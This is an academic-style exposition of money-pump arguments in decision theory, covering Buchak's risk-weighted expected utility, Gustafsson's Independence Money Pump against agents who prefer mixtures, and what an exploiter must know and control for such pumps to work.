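The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows agents to violate independence in the opposite direction. Doody, in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, explains how it values a gamble. Start with the utility of the worst result. Then go up through the results in order, and for each one add the improvement over the result below it, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. For two results this gives

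value = u(worst) + r(p) × (u(best) − u(worst)).

If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as in Buchak's usual example r(p) = p², the chance of doing better than the worst result gets less weight than it does in expected utility.

Doody gives an example with two bets on a horse that has a 1/4 chance of winning. Bet f pays 4 if the horse wins and 2 otherwise. Bet g pays 1 if the horse wins and 3 otherwise. With r(p) = p², and counting the payoffs as utilities, the two bets and a coin toss between them have these values:

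f: 2 + (1/4)² × 2 = 2.125

g: 1 + (3/4)² × 2 = 2.125

toss: 1 + (7/8)² × 1 + (4/8)² × 1 + (1/8)² × 1 ≈ 2.031

The agent is indifferent between the two bets but would pay about 0.09 to avoid tossing a coin to decide between them. The toss has a 7/8 chance of paying at least 2, a 4/8 chance of paying at least 3 and a 1/8 chance of paying 4. The agent refuses to trade a sure 2.125 for the toss, so an exploiter cannot start the pump with that offer.

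No other choice of gambles would help the exploiter, because a convex r always makes preferences quasi-convex. Take two gambles F and G, and let p and q be their chances of doing at least as well as some given result. If we mix them with weights λ and 1 − λ, the mixture's chance of doing at least that well is λp + (1 − λ)q. Since r is convex,

r(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≤ λr(p) + (1 − λ)r(q).

This holds for every result. Multiplying each inequality by the improvement in utility at that result, which is never negative, and adding them up gives

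value of the mixture ≤ λ × value of F + (1 − λ) × value of G.

The right-hand side is an average of the two gambles' values, so the mixture is no better than the better gamble. With r(p) = p², the preferences also meet Green's two assumptions, so by Theorem 3 the agent cannot be money-pumped if it starts with a sure outcome.

Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, gave this short argument and also proved the much harder converse, that r must be convex if it is strictly increasing and the agent's preferences are quasi-convex. An exploiter facing a risk-weighted agent therefore only needs to know the shape of r. If r is strictly increasing but not convex throughout, there is a pair of gambles that the agent would rather mix than take singly.

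If r(p) = √p and utility equals dollars, a 1/4 chance of $2 is worth √(1/4) × 2 = $1, so the agent is indifferent between this gamble and $1 for certain. A fair coin toss between the gamble and the sure dollar has a 5/8 chance of paying at least $1 and a 1/8 chance of paying $2, so it is worth √(5/8) + √(1/8), or about $1.14. An agent that starts with $1.10 will swap it for the toss. On heads, the agent gets $1. On tails, it gets the gamble, which it then swaps for $1.01. Either way, it loses at least 9 cents, and no parties with conflicting interests are involved.

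Without the requirement that r be strictly increasing, some agents have quasi-convex preferences although r is not convex, as Wang and Wu (2022) note in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*. Agents that rank gambles by a quantile, such as the median, are an example. The median of a mixture always lies between the medians of the gambles mixed, so an agent that looks only at medians never prefers a mixture to each of the gambles in it. The agent is still easy to exploit. It will accept a 60% chance of $10 in place of $10 for certain, because both have a median of $10. The agent does not always prefer the dominating prospect, so Theorem 3 does not apply to it.

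Doody raises a different problem for agents with a convex r, as an objection to Buchak's theory. One door offers the agent a choice of bet f, bet g or $2.125 in cash. Another door offers $2.0625 in cash. The agent is indifferent among the three prizes behind the first door and prefers each of them to the $2.0625. But if it expects to pick one of the three at random, it values the first door at only 2. It therefore opens the second door, although it could have opened the first and taken $2.125 for certain.

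The agent loses here because it predicts its own later choice and dislikes the randomness it expects there. It does not accept a series of swaps one at a time, so the loss is compatible with Theorem 3. The result also depends on how the agent expects to break the tie. If it would first choose between two of the prizes and then between the chosen prize and the third, the first door is worth about 2.078 under at least one order of comparison, and the agent opens it. Doody counts this dependence on procedure as a reason to reject the theory.

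## Building a pump against an agent that looks ahead

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices, so it escapes the simplest pump against a preference for mixing. Suppose the composite agent holds the compromise of (0.49, 0.49). It knows that the exploiter will first offer a toss between L and R and then, once the coin has landed, a compromise of (0.31, 0.31). Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that after the toss it will hold L or R, each worth 0.30, and will accept 0.31 in exchange. It would therefore end with 0.31 if it took the toss, so it declines and keeps its 0.49.

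The pump that sells the holder of R a coin toss between R and a slightly reduced L, and then a swap back to R, also fails. An agent that foresees both offers refuses the toss, because it knows that it will end up with R whichever way the coin lands, with each party at least 0.02 poorer.

An agent can carry out every plan it makes and still pay for something it could have had for free. This contradicts the claim in *On The Independence Axiom* that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps in general because they never form a plan that they later abandon. Both of the pumps above require the agent to give up something certain for the toss. If the agent already holds the toss, the exploiter can instead charge it for being left alone.

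### Paying to be spared an offer

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this scheme the Independence Money Pump. It derives from a decision tree that Hammond published in 1988. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) criticizes Hammond's argument for the axioms of expected utility and replaces it with a related one modelled on the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

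Call the slightly reduced L "L-minus". It gives the parties (0.89, 0.09) and is worth about 0.283, while R gives them (0.1, 0.9) and is worth 0.300. The agent starts with a fair toss between L-minus and R, which gives each party an expected utility of 0.495 and so is worth 0.495. It knows everything that follows in advance:

1. Before the coin lands, the exploiter offers to go away for a fee of 0.05 from each party. If the agent pays, it keeps whatever the coin selects, minus the fee, and hears no more offers.
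2. If the agent refuses to pay, the coin lands anyway. If it selects R, the agent keeps R and the dealings end.
3. If the coin selects L-minus, the exploiter offers R in exchange for it, free of charge.

At the last choice, the agent compares 0.300 with 0.283 and takes R. If it refuses the fee, it therefore gets R however the coin lands, which is worth 0.30. Paying the fee leaves each party with an expected 0.445, so the agent pays.

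| Plan | If the coin selects L-minus | If the coin selects R | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the fee and keep what the coin selects | (0.89, 0.09) | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.495 |
| Pay the fee | (0.84, 0.04) | (0.05, 0.85) | 0.445 |
| Refuse the fee and swap L-minus for R | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.300 |

The same coin decides the result in every row, so we can compare the first two rows column by column. Whichever way the coin lands, paying the fee leaves each party 0.05 worse off than refusing it and keeping what the coin selects.

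When the last offer comes, the agent sees it as a small gain, because R is slightly better than L-minus and the swap is free. Before the coin lands, the agent wants to prevent the same offer, because the first party can get more than 0.1 only if the coin selects L-minus, and the swap would remove that chance. The agent therefore pays to keep its later self from being offered the swap, and the exploiter never has to hand over anything.

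The agent would pay any fee below 0.495 − 0.30 = 0.195. A flat fee can't go that high in this example, because the second party has only 0.09 to lose if the coin selects L-minus. But the exploiter can get almost all of the 0.195 by charging only the winner of the toss, because a half-chance of paying 0.39 costs each party 0.195 on average.

The tree doesn't let the agent toss a coin to make its choices. At the last choice, an agent with a preference for mixing would rather toss between L-minus and R than take either. If it could toss once more and had to accept the result, refusing the fee would give it a 1/4 chance of L-minus and a 3/4 chance of R, worth about 0.456. It would refuse to pay a fee of 0.05 but would still pay 0.03.

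### From a tie to a strict preference

The pump needs two strict preferences. The agent must prefer R to L-minus, or it would not accept the last offer, and it must prefer the toss between L-minus and R to R alone, or it would not pay to protect the toss. If the exploiter used the original L instead of L-minus, an agent indifferent between L and R would have only the second preference, and it might settle the tie at the last choice by keeping L. If it was sure it would keep L, it would value refusing the fee at 0.50 and pay nothing.

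The exploiter breaks the tie by making one option slightly worse. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a general method for this, using what Gustafsson calls a souring, which is a version of a prospect that is certain to be worse in some respect the agent cares about and is otherwise the same. For the composite agent, the method has three steps.

1. The agent strictly prefers the toss between L and R, worth 0.50, to R, worth 0.30. It should therefore still prefer the toss after losing a little on both sides of the coin. If each party loses 0.01 either way, the toss is worth 0.49.
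2. L-minus is worse than L, and L is exactly as good as R, so the agent strictly prefers R to L-minus.
3. Now return the 0.01 to each party on the R side only. An improvement on one side of a toss improves the toss, so the toss between L-minus and R is worth more than 0.49. (It is worth 0.495.) The agent therefore still strictly prefers it to R.

We could skip the recipe for a geometric evaluator and compute the values, but the recipe is useful against an agent whose formula nobody knows. It works as long as the agent's preferences are transitive, the agent would pay some small price for anything it strictly prefers, and the agent always prefers a lottery with one side improved to the original lottery.

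The exploiter can choose how much worse to make L. Taking 0.05 from each party instead of 0.01 lowers the value of L to about 0.21, which gives the agent a much stronger reason to accept the swap. The toss loses only half as much value as L, so the most the agent would pay falls from 0.195 to just 0.175.

An agent that prefers X to Y, and prefers some mixture of the two to X, already has the two strict preferences the pump needs, so the exploiter can leave the options as they are. Any preference for mixing therefore provides both strict preferences, though if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, the exploiter must first make one of them slightly worse.

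### Why the payment comes first

Backward induction requires the agent to predict every later choice, including choices it could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, doubt that a rational agent must expect to choose rationally at those points. An agent that reached one would already have acted irrationally, so it would have some reason to doubt its own rationality and might keep acting irrationally.

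This doubt undermines an earlier pump that Rabinowicz built in 2000 against cyclic preferences. In the version with the dean and the candidate, the dean repeats any offer the candidate refuses and stops after three offers. By backward induction, the candidate accepts all three and ends up with the full professorship minus a payment. But suppose he predicts that if he accepts the first offer, he will choose badly later and finish with the assistant post, whereas if he refuses it, he will finish with the associate post. He prefers the associate post to the assistant post, so he should refuse. Accepting is then irrational, and he predicted bad choices after just such a move, so his prediction supports itself and he escapes the pump.

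Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by using decision trees in which the recommended move always ends the agent's choices. They call these trees BI-terminating, after backward induction. The Independence Money Pump is BI-terminating because the agent has no further choices after it pays or after it takes R at the last choice. In such a tree, we need to assume only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, at choices it can reach without having acted irrationally.

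Suppose that refusing the fee is rational. Then the agent can reach the last choice without having acted irrationally, so it can trust itself to choose rationally there, which means taking R. Refusing is therefore worth 0.30 and paying is worth 0.445, so refusing is not rational, which contradicts the supposition. The proof needs no assumption about what an agent would do after irrationally refusing the fee.

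Gustafsson and Rabinowicz considered whether paying is also irrational in their own pump, which would leave the agent with no rational move. They answered that paying is obviously rational for an agent that expects the worse result if it refuses, and that the agent may well expect this.

Self-regulation, a rule that Arif Ahmed proposed for agents with cyclic preferences, doesn't stop the composite agent from paying. Under this rule, an agent avoids, if it can, any option that its own later rational choices could turn into a result it would not have picked from all the available plans. The composite agent would have picked the plan worth 0.495. Paying leads to 0.445 and refusing leads to 0.30, so both options break the rule. Since the agent can't avoid breaking it, the rule excludes neither option, and the agent pays because it prefers 0.445 to 0.30.

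### The assumptions, one at a time

The pump assumes **decision-tree separability**, the principle that what can no longer happen does not affect a choice. It relies on this at the last choice, where the agent compares L-minus with R and ignores that the coin could have landed the other way. The geometric formula does not determine whether a composite agent does this. If the agent applies the formula to what can still happen, L-minus is worth 0.283 and R is worth 0.300, so it swaps. If it applies the formula to the whole tree as it looked at the start, the plan that keeps L-minus is worth 0.495 and the plan that swaps is worth 0.30, so it keeps L-minus. An agent that calculates the second way refuses the fee and loses nothing. Resolute agents choose this way, and whether they are right to is a separate dispute.

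Before using the pump on a composite agent, the exploiter has to find out both the agent's formula and when the agent applies it.

**The agent will pay some small price for what it strictly prefers.** Without this assumption, an agent could escape every pump by never paying for anything. The composite agent satisfies it with a margin of 0.195. The price must be something the agent cares about because, as Gustafsson remarks in *Money-Pump Arguments*, it isn't irrational to freely lose money if you don't prefer having more of it.

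An agent might also care only about whole units of something, such as the smallest coin in circulation, and prefer the toss by less than one unit. The exploiter can then charge one unit with a small probability. It collects only some of the time, but it still risks nothing.

**A rational agent that knows the tree is not exploited.** In Gustafsson's narrow version of this principle, an agent violates it if it follows a plan that gives it the same prospect as refusing all the exploiter's offers, minus a cost. The composite agent does this. Refusing both the fee and the swap would leave it with the toss, worth 0.495, but it ends up with the same toss minus 0.05.

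The principle does not cover every bad bargain. Suppose an agent with foresight holds L and can buy tosses at 0.05 each, but the exploiter will leave for good if it refuses the first. The agent knows that if it buys the first toss, it will buy the second too. It prefers buying both to keeping L, so it buys both, although it would have done better to buy one and stop. It has not paid for what it could have kept by walking away, because walking away would have left it with L. Gustafsson keeps such cases apart because agents with faultless preferences can also miss a sure benefit when they face an infinite series of offers. If missing a sure benefit were always treated as a fault, those agents would be wrongly faulted too.

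*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* examines a similar loss, in which an agent pays to commit itself in advance to the choice it prefers at the start. The paper considers this a more promising basis for criticism than Hammond's argument, but applies its dilemma about prospects and outcomes here too. It argues that an agent that values prospects in their own right can't be faulted for its choices, and that one that values only outcomes could have avoided the loss without changing its preferences.

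Gustafsson replies that we can hold the agent both to its preferences among the prospects open at the start and to its preferences among those open later. These two standards never conflict for an expected-utility maximizer, so on this view, if they conflict at the last choice, the agent's preferences are at fault. This reply should satisfy anyone who already accepts both standards, but a defender of mixing can reject one of them, and the pump gives no independent reason to keep it.

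The philosopher Brian Hedden also offers a defence, comparing the agent's earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated, although neither is irrational. Gustafsson answers that the two players have different preferences, whereas the agent has the same preferences throughout and ought to be able to coordinate with itself.

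This answer fits the candidate with cyclic preferences better than it fits the composite agent. The candidate prefers the assistant post to the full professorship at both the start and the end, so his earlier self agrees with what his later self would do at the last choice. The composite agent prefers R to L-minus throughout, but before the toss it wants to keep L-minus if the coin selects it, and afterwards it wants to swap L-minus for R. Its earlier and later selves rank prospects in the same way but want different things at the last choice, much as the prisoners do.

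The argument requires only one possible tree, and such a tree is possible because the composite agent's outcomes fit into any tree. These outcomes don't include how they came about, unlike the mother's fairly won treat.

Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force the agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation. He argues that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on which situations it happens to face. On this assumption, pointing out that exploiters are rare doesn't defend the agent's preferences. Predicting whether an agent will lose money doesn't require the assumption, but it does require knowing how likely the agent is to meet an exploiter.

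### Some versions of independence are easier to defend

Gustafsson's (2020) *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* compares what is needed to defend several versions of the axiom. The weakest version, which forbids only a strict reversal, requires the least to defend. Gustafsson's argument for it uses a tree with no fee. The composite agent holds the coin toss between L-minus and R, and if the coin selects L-minus, the agent can take R instead.

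He assumes that a rational agent never follows a plan at a point in a tree if it prefers the prospect of another plan available there. Before the coin lands, planning to keep L-minus is worth 0.495 and planning to swap it is worth 0.30, so the agent must not follow the plan to swap. If the coin selects L-minus, swapping is worth 0.300 and keeping is worth 0.283, so the agent must not follow the plan to keep. It therefore breaks the rule whether it keeps or swaps. His only other assumption is that one possible situation like this is enough to show that the agent's preferences are irrational.

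This argument requires neither a payment nor any prediction, but its rule is demanding because the agent must follow both its ranking of plans before the toss and its ranking afterwards. A defender of mixing will say that one ranking should override the other. The money pump relies on a less demanding rule, that the agent should not pay for what it could have kept, but it also needs a fee and backward induction.

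| Version of independence | What it requires | What Gustafsson adds to the two assumptions above |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | If the agent prefers X to Y, it does not prefer the mixture containing Y to the matching mixture containing X | Nothing |
| For constant outcomes | A strict preference between two mixtures does not reverse when the part they share changes | A small price; a lottery that is better in every result is better |
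| Strong | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers the mixture containing X | A small price; completeness; transitivity; a lottery that is better in one result and no worse in the others is better |
| Full | The agent ranks the two mixtures exactly as it ranks X and Y | The same as for the strong version |

People who choose as in the Allais paradox violate the version for constant outcomes, but that choice pattern alone does not violate the weakest version or the strong one. Exploiting them requires a different pump, and *Money-Pump Arguments* gives one that works on agents with foresight. It can use the amounts from the earlier Allais example. If a coin lands heads, the agent gets a 34% chance of $2,400. If it lands tails, the agent gets a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. After the toss, the exploiter will offer, for two cents, the option the agent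 prefers: a 33% chance of $2,500 on heads, or $2,400 for certain on tails.

The agent would accept either swap, but the two together leave its overall chances unchanged at 16.5% for $2,500, 50% for $2,400 and 33.5% for nothing. The agent can see before the toss that it would pay two cents for the chances it already has, so it pays one cent for the exploiter to go away. It could have kept the same chances for free by refusing every offer. This pump does not depend on a preference for mixing, so it also works on agents with quasi-convex preferences, which Green's procedure cannot exploit if they start with something certain.

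The weakest version does not imply expected utility theory, even together with completeness, transitivity and continuity. Gustafsson proves this with a deliberately implausible rule for lotteries over good, neutral and cancelling outcomes. The value of a lottery is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. An agent that follows this rule prefers a good outcome, worth 1, to a neutral one, worth 0. If each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, the first mixture is worth ½ − ½ = 0. The second would be worth −½, which the rule raises to 0, so the agent is indifferent between the mixtures. Mixing never strictly reverses the agent's preferences, so the agent satisfies the weakest version, but an expected-utility maximizer that preferred the good outcome to the neutral one would also prefer the first mixture to the second.

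An agent that follows this rule never prefers a mixture of options to each of the options in it. An agent that prefers a mixture of two options to each of them, and strictly prefers one of the two to the other, violates even the weakest version. A critic of preferences for mixing can therefore use the argument with the fewest assumptions, although defending all of expected utility theory also requires completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle. If the two options are tied, the critic also needs the three steps that break the tie, but each step holds on the values that a geometric evaluator itself assigns.

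## What the exploiter must know and control

To argue that a preference is irrational, a critic needs to describe only one possible situation in which the agent pays for something it could have kept. Whether anyone could actually take money from a particular agent depends on what the exploiter knows about the agent, how much control the exploiter has over the coin and the options, and whether the exploiter has rivals.

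The pump against a myopic agent works best if the agent doesn't hear about the second offer until the coin has landed. But for the pump against a sophisticated agent to work, the agent must hear about the later offer in advance and believe that it will come.

### Pricing the offers

Green assumes that the exploiter fully knows the agent's preferences. A real exploiter could manage with less knowledge, but a mistake can cost it the whole profit. In the dollar version of the myopic pump, the exploiter takes $98 from the two parties for a ticket that will pay them $100 between them, then buys the ticket back for $62 after the coin lands. If it tries to save money by bidding only (0.29, 0.29), or $58, the composite agent refuses, because it values L and R at 0.30 each. If the exploiter can't bid again, it has to pay out on the ticket and loses $2 overall. The agent has exchanged a compromise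 worth 0.49 for a toss worth 0.50, which is a good trade by its own ranking.

An error in the first price is harmless by comparison. If the exploiter asks for 0.51 for the toss, the agent refuses and nobody loses anything. The exploiter also has some room for error in the second price, since any bid between 0.30 and 0.49 will succeed and leave it a profit. If it can bid repeatedly, it can start low and go up. A myopic agent takes the first bid above 0.30, while an agent that expects better bids will wait.

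The exploiter can also be wrong about what kind of agent it faces. An agent that takes the arithmetic mean of the parties' utilities values L, R and the toss all at 0.50. It too will give up the compromise, worth 0.49, for the toss, but it will then refuse an option worth 0.31. So the first sale doesn't show that the agent prefers mixing. To find out, a cautious exploiter could offer L alone in exchange for the compromise, then R alone, and then the toss. The averaging agent accepts L, which costs the exploiter $2. The geometric evaluator refuses L and R and accepts the toss.

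An exploiter may need more than an accurate list of the agent's preferences between pairs of options, because the list doesn't settle how the agent will behave in a series of offers. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and showed that behaviour can be invulnerable, and also meet a separate requirement they call maximal opportunism, while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They had to add two conditions to maximal opportunism to derive choices that follow a single ranking and obey the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for bets on events. An exploiter who finds a violation of independence therefore still has to find out what the agent does between one offer and the next.

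### Who sees the coin

Both pumps require the agent to learn how the coin landed while it can still change the outcome. Until then it holds a toss worth 0.50 and has no reason to accept 0.31. An agent is therefore safe from both pumps if it can, for free, leave the result in a sealed envelope until it is too late to swap. If the seal costs money, a sophisticated agent will pay as much for it as it would pay the exploiter to go away, up to 0.195 from each party, because either purchase secures the toss it already holds.

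Hiding the result from the exploiter alone protects the agent much less. An exploiter can bid 0.31 for whichever option the coin has selected without knowing which one it is. This works even when the two options differ in value. Suppose we improve R to (0.2, 0.9), which the agent values at about 0.42. A fair toss between L and the improved R is worth about 0.52 to the agent. An exploiter who sees the coin can bid 0.31 after L and 0.43 after the improved R. One who can't see it can bid 0.43 in both cases and still pay well under 0.52. A single price like this exists for every preference for mixing, because the agent ranks the mixture above the better of the two options.

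### Starting with a risk

Observation matters much more when the agent's starting position is itself risky. Green's Theorem 2 covers this case. It applies even to agents with quasi-convex preferences, as long as they violate independence. Such an agent is indifferent between some lotteries F and G but strictly prefers a mixture of G and H to the matching mixture of F and H. The exploiter needs to find the agent holding the mixture of F and H, and then proceeds as follows:

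1. It splits the agent's risk into two stages. The first stage determines whether the agent faces F or H, and the overall chances stay the same.
2. Before the first stage, it offers to put G in the place of F. The agent strictly prefers the mixture with G, so it will pay a small fee.
3. If the first stage leads to G, the exploiter offers F back. The agent likes F as much as G, and better than G minus the fee, so the exploiter can return F and keep part of the fee.

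The agent ends up with its original claim minus a little money, whatever happens.

The earlier Allais preferences show how this works with amounts. One of 100 numbered tickets will win, and the agent holds a claim to $2,400 if the winner is among tickets 1 to 34. It would rather have $2,500 on tickets 1 to 33, so it pays a cent to swap. The exploiter then reveals only whether the winner is among the first 34. If it is, the agent has a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Suppose the agent now prefers $2,400 for certain and pays another cent to swap back. It has its original claim again and is one or two cents poorer. (If it would rather keep the 33/34 chance of $2,500, the exploiter can run the scheme in the other direction, starting from the other pair of Allais lotteries.)

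The proof assumes that the agent values a two-stage lottery the same as a single lottery with the same overall chances. If the agent dislikes waiting through stages, the exploiter might have to pay it to accept the two-stage version.

The theorem also assumes that the exploiter can observe the outcome of the agent's original risk and tie its offers to it. In the ticket example, the same draw settles the original claim and everything the exploiter offers in its place. Green distinguishes this from the case where the exploiter has to use a random device of its own. Suppose the agent holds a claim to $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and a series of swaps leaves it with an even chance of receiving $99 or paying $1. The exploiter takes over the original claim. If it can use the agent's coin, it pays $99 on heads and collects $1 on tails, so it gains exactly $1 either way. If it has to toss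 its own coin, there are four equally likely cases:

| Agent's coin | Exploiter's coin | Original claim pays the exploiter | Exploiter pays the agent | Exploiter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | $100 | $99 | $1 |
| Heads | Tails | $100 | −$1 | $101 |
| Tails | Heads | $0 | $99 | −$99 |
| Tails | Tails | $0 | −$1 | $1 |

The exploiter still gains $1 on average, but it has a one-in-four chance of losing $99. Green points out that this may be enough for an exploiter that is neutral about risk or can repeat the deal with many agents. An exploiter relying on repetition would need a lot of agents. After 5,000 independent deals, the average total gain is $5,000, but the standard deviation is also about $5,000, so the exploiter still has roughly a 16% chance of an overall loss.

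In both cases the agent faces an even chance of $99 or −$1, which is worse than the even chance of $100 or nothing it started with. But only the observing exploiter leaves the agent worse off, on every possible result, than it would have been with its original claim. If the exploiter uses a separate coin, an agent whose original claim would have paid nothing may end up with $99.

### Does the exploiter need to know more than the agent?

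A bookmaker who already knows which horse won can take money from anyone, however sensible their preferences, so philosophers who use Dutch books to criticize people's beliefs usually require the bookmaker to know nothing relevant that the bettor doesn't. *Money-Pump Arguments* likewise requires that the agent in a money pump know the whole set-up in advance, and that the exploiter not rely on information the agent lacks about what will happen.

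An exploiter can profit from knowing its own plans when the agent does not. Suppose a sophisticated composite agent holds a compromise of (0.40, 0.40), worth $80, and the exploiter offers to exchange it for a toss between L and R. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the exploiter will come back after the toss and offer 0.31. If the agent takes the toss, each party expects ½ × 0.31 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.405, which is more than 0.40, so the agent accepts. An exploiter who always intended to come back then buys the ticket for $62 and makes $18. The agent's only mistake was its estimate of the exploiter's intentions.

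If the exploiter does come back half the time, it makes $18 in those cases and loses $20 in the others, when it has to pay out $100 on a ticket it sold for $80, so it loses $1 on average. Gustafsson mentions a suggestion by Briggs that fits this example well: the exploiter's behaviour should match the agent's expectations, whether or not the exploiter knows anything the agent doesn't.

Neither main pump requires the exploiter to have extra information about the coin or to keep an offer secret. A critic who demonstrates the myopic pump by surprising someone with the second offer shows very little, because a surprise can also leave a person with faultless preferences worse off.

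### The tree the agent has in mind

A sophisticated agent pays the exploiter to go away only if it thinks the later offer is likely enough. In the fee pump, the agent holds a toss between L-minus and R, and the exploiter asks for 0.05 from each party to leave. If the agent refuses and thinks the later offer has probability q, it expects to end up with L-minus with probability (1 − q)/2. At q = 0.5, refusing is worth about 0.456, compared with 0.445 for paying. The agent pays only if q is above about 0.56. Reducing the fee to 0.01 lowers this threshold to about 0.26.

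The agent has some reason to be sceptical. Once the agent has refused the fee, the exploiter would lose $2 by carrying on, because it would hand over R, worth $100 to the parties together, in exchange for L-minus, worth $98. Unless the exploiter has committed itself or wants a reputation for keeping its word, it will do better to leave.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, bases a general defence on the difference between the tree a theorist draws and the tree the agent envisages. He writes about ambiguity, where the agent doesn't know the odds, rather than lotteries with stated probabilities. An investor knows that a new drug has a 1/3 chance of performing regularly, but not how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. She prefers a bet on regular performance to a bet on good performance. If both bets also pay on bad performance, her preference switches,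 because regular-or-bad has unknown odds and good-or-bad has a known chance of 2/3.

The usual objection assumes that someone will tell her whether the performance was bad. If she learns it wasn't, the extra payout no longer matters, so she will rank the two bets the same way with or without it. She should therefore rank them the same way at the start, if her plans are to agree with her later preferences. Hill replies that this follows only if she expects exactly that report. If she thinks she may also hear nothing, she must plan for that case too, and in it she may keep her original preference. Her plans are then consistent with what she expects to want.

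Hill also considers an investor who expects exactly that report. He proves that if she is dynamically consistent in his sense, her beliefs must have a special structure under which her preferences don't switch. To make a case against her, a critic would have to show both that she has the troublesome preferences and that she expects exactly the critic's decision tree.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, assume that the agent is fully informed about its choice situation. Their agent prefers a bet on heads to a bet that there is extraterrestrial life, and also prefers a bet on tails to a bet that there isn't. Suppose it is going to learn whether the two facts match, where a match means either heads and life or tails and no life. If they match, the bets in each pair pay off in the same cases, so the agent no longer prefers one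 to the other. If they don't match, heads pays exactly when "no life" does, and tails pays exactly when "life" does. Preferring heads to "life" is then the same as preferring "no life" to tails, so the agent can't keep both of its original preferences. Whatever it learns, at least one of them will disappear or reverse, and the agent can foresee this. Elga and Gustafsson argue that any agent in this position is open to a money pump.

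The argument makes few assumptions about the agent, but a real exploiter would also have to find out which of the two preferences the agent would give up. It would then have to be able to tell the agent whether the facts match, which is hard when the facts concern extraterrestrial life.

Hill could answer that an agent that expects exactly this news, and is consistent in his sense, won't have both preferences to begin with. The agent is protected because its preferences depend on what it expects to learn, so an exploiter who explains the set-up convincingly may remove the preference it wanted to exploit. Gustafsson argues that if an agent revises its preferences to escape a pump, having a safe alternative does nothing to vindicate the original ones. Hill would probably deny that the agent has revised its preferences, since on his account the original ones belonged to an agent that expected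 different news.

Hill's argument helps the composite agent less. This agent knows the odds of the coin, so learning the exploiter's plan gives it no reason to change its beliefs about how the coin will land. It ranks the toss above R in any decision tree. It can truthfully say that it never expected the later offer, but that defence fails once the exploiter convinces it that the offer will come.

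### Controlling the toss and the options

The exploiter needs time to make the second offer after the coin selects an option and before the selection takes effect. If the coin triggers the choice directly, say by setting off a machine that buys a non-refundable ticket to one of two cities, the exploiter has no chance to make that offer.

Some choices take effect immediately but can still be undone at a cost. The cost can protect the agent, because its preference for swapping may be very weak. If exchanging L-minus for R costs each party 0.01, they end up with (0.09, 0.89), which the geometric evaluator ranks equal to the (0.89, 0.09) it already holds. At any higher cost, it keeps L-minus and has no reason to pay the exploiter to go away. The exploiter can avoid this problem by finding an agent whose L is worse. If L gives each party 0.05 less than the original, the agent will still swap at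 any cost below 0.05, and it will pay almost as much as before to be left alone.

The exploiter must also be able to deliver everything it offers. In the myopic pump, it has to pay out up to $100 on the ticket if the second sale fails. In the fee pump, it normally hands over nothing, but an agent that knows the exploiter doesn't have R will ignore the threat. Many preferences for mixing concern options that no outsider could supply, such as where a couple's families live.

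*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects one scheme against cyclic preferences in which the agent always pays for something it could have had for free. The objection is that nobody can predict which of three things the agent will choose, so to get the payment, the exploiter may have to hand over something other than what the agent started with. Gustafsson thinks this makes the scheme less profitable and the agent look less irrational, since the agent may end up with something it prefers to what it had.

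### Rival exploiters

The second trade in the myopic pump is profitable because the agent sells for $62 a ticket that will pay $100. Anyone else who understood the ticket would bid more. With enough rival bidders, the bids would rise from 0.31 for each party towards 0.50, and the agent, which started with 0.49, would finish slightly better off. The exploiter who sold the ticket for $98 would lose $2.

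Etchart similarly suggested in 2002 that free entry to the market would bring down the price of exploitation. Gustafsson replies that competition would reduce each exploiter's profit, but the victims would still lose their money. He is right if the exploiters merely divide the same amount of the agent's money among themselves. But if they have to outbid one another for the agent's business, as in the ticket example, the agent keeps the money.

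Formal models of markets give similar results. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) shows that competition protects consumers whom a monopolist could have exploited, even if they have wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson 2004) adds that once trading is costly, exploitation is plausible only against people who misjudge what they will do later. Both results concern preferences over time, and the 2007 model assumes that those preferences are separable across periods, so the results don't automatically cover a preference for mixing. In *Money pumps in the market* (2006), traders can exploit people who use non-rational choice procedures, but the market limits how much they can take.

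Rivals do less for the sophisticated agent. It gains nothing by paying one exploiter to go away if another can turn up after the toss with the same offer. If anyone might offer R for L-minus, the agent keeps its money and takes R when the offer comes. No one has profited, but the agent has still lost the toss. It would need a different kind of rival, one that sells a way to seal the result or make it final. Competition among such sellers would push the price down towards the cost of providing the seal.

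### A checklist for building or judging a pump

Some of these requirements apply to only one kind of pump, as the first column indicates.

| Requirement | Why the pump needs it | How the agent can deny it |
|---|---|---|
| The exploiter knows roughly what the agent will accept | A bid of 0.29 after the toss fails and leaves the exploiter to pay out on the ticket | Keep its valuations private, or hold out for higher bids |
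| The agent learns the result while it can still swap | Until then it holds a toss worth 0.50 and refuses 0.31 | Leave the result sealed |
| The exploiter can tie its offers to the outcome of the agent's original risk (risky starting positions only) | Otherwise it profits only on average and may lose heavily | Hold claims whose outcomes outsiders can't observe |
| The agent values a staged lottery like a single one (Theorem 2) | The exploiter has to split the risk without changing its value | Refuse to have the risk split |
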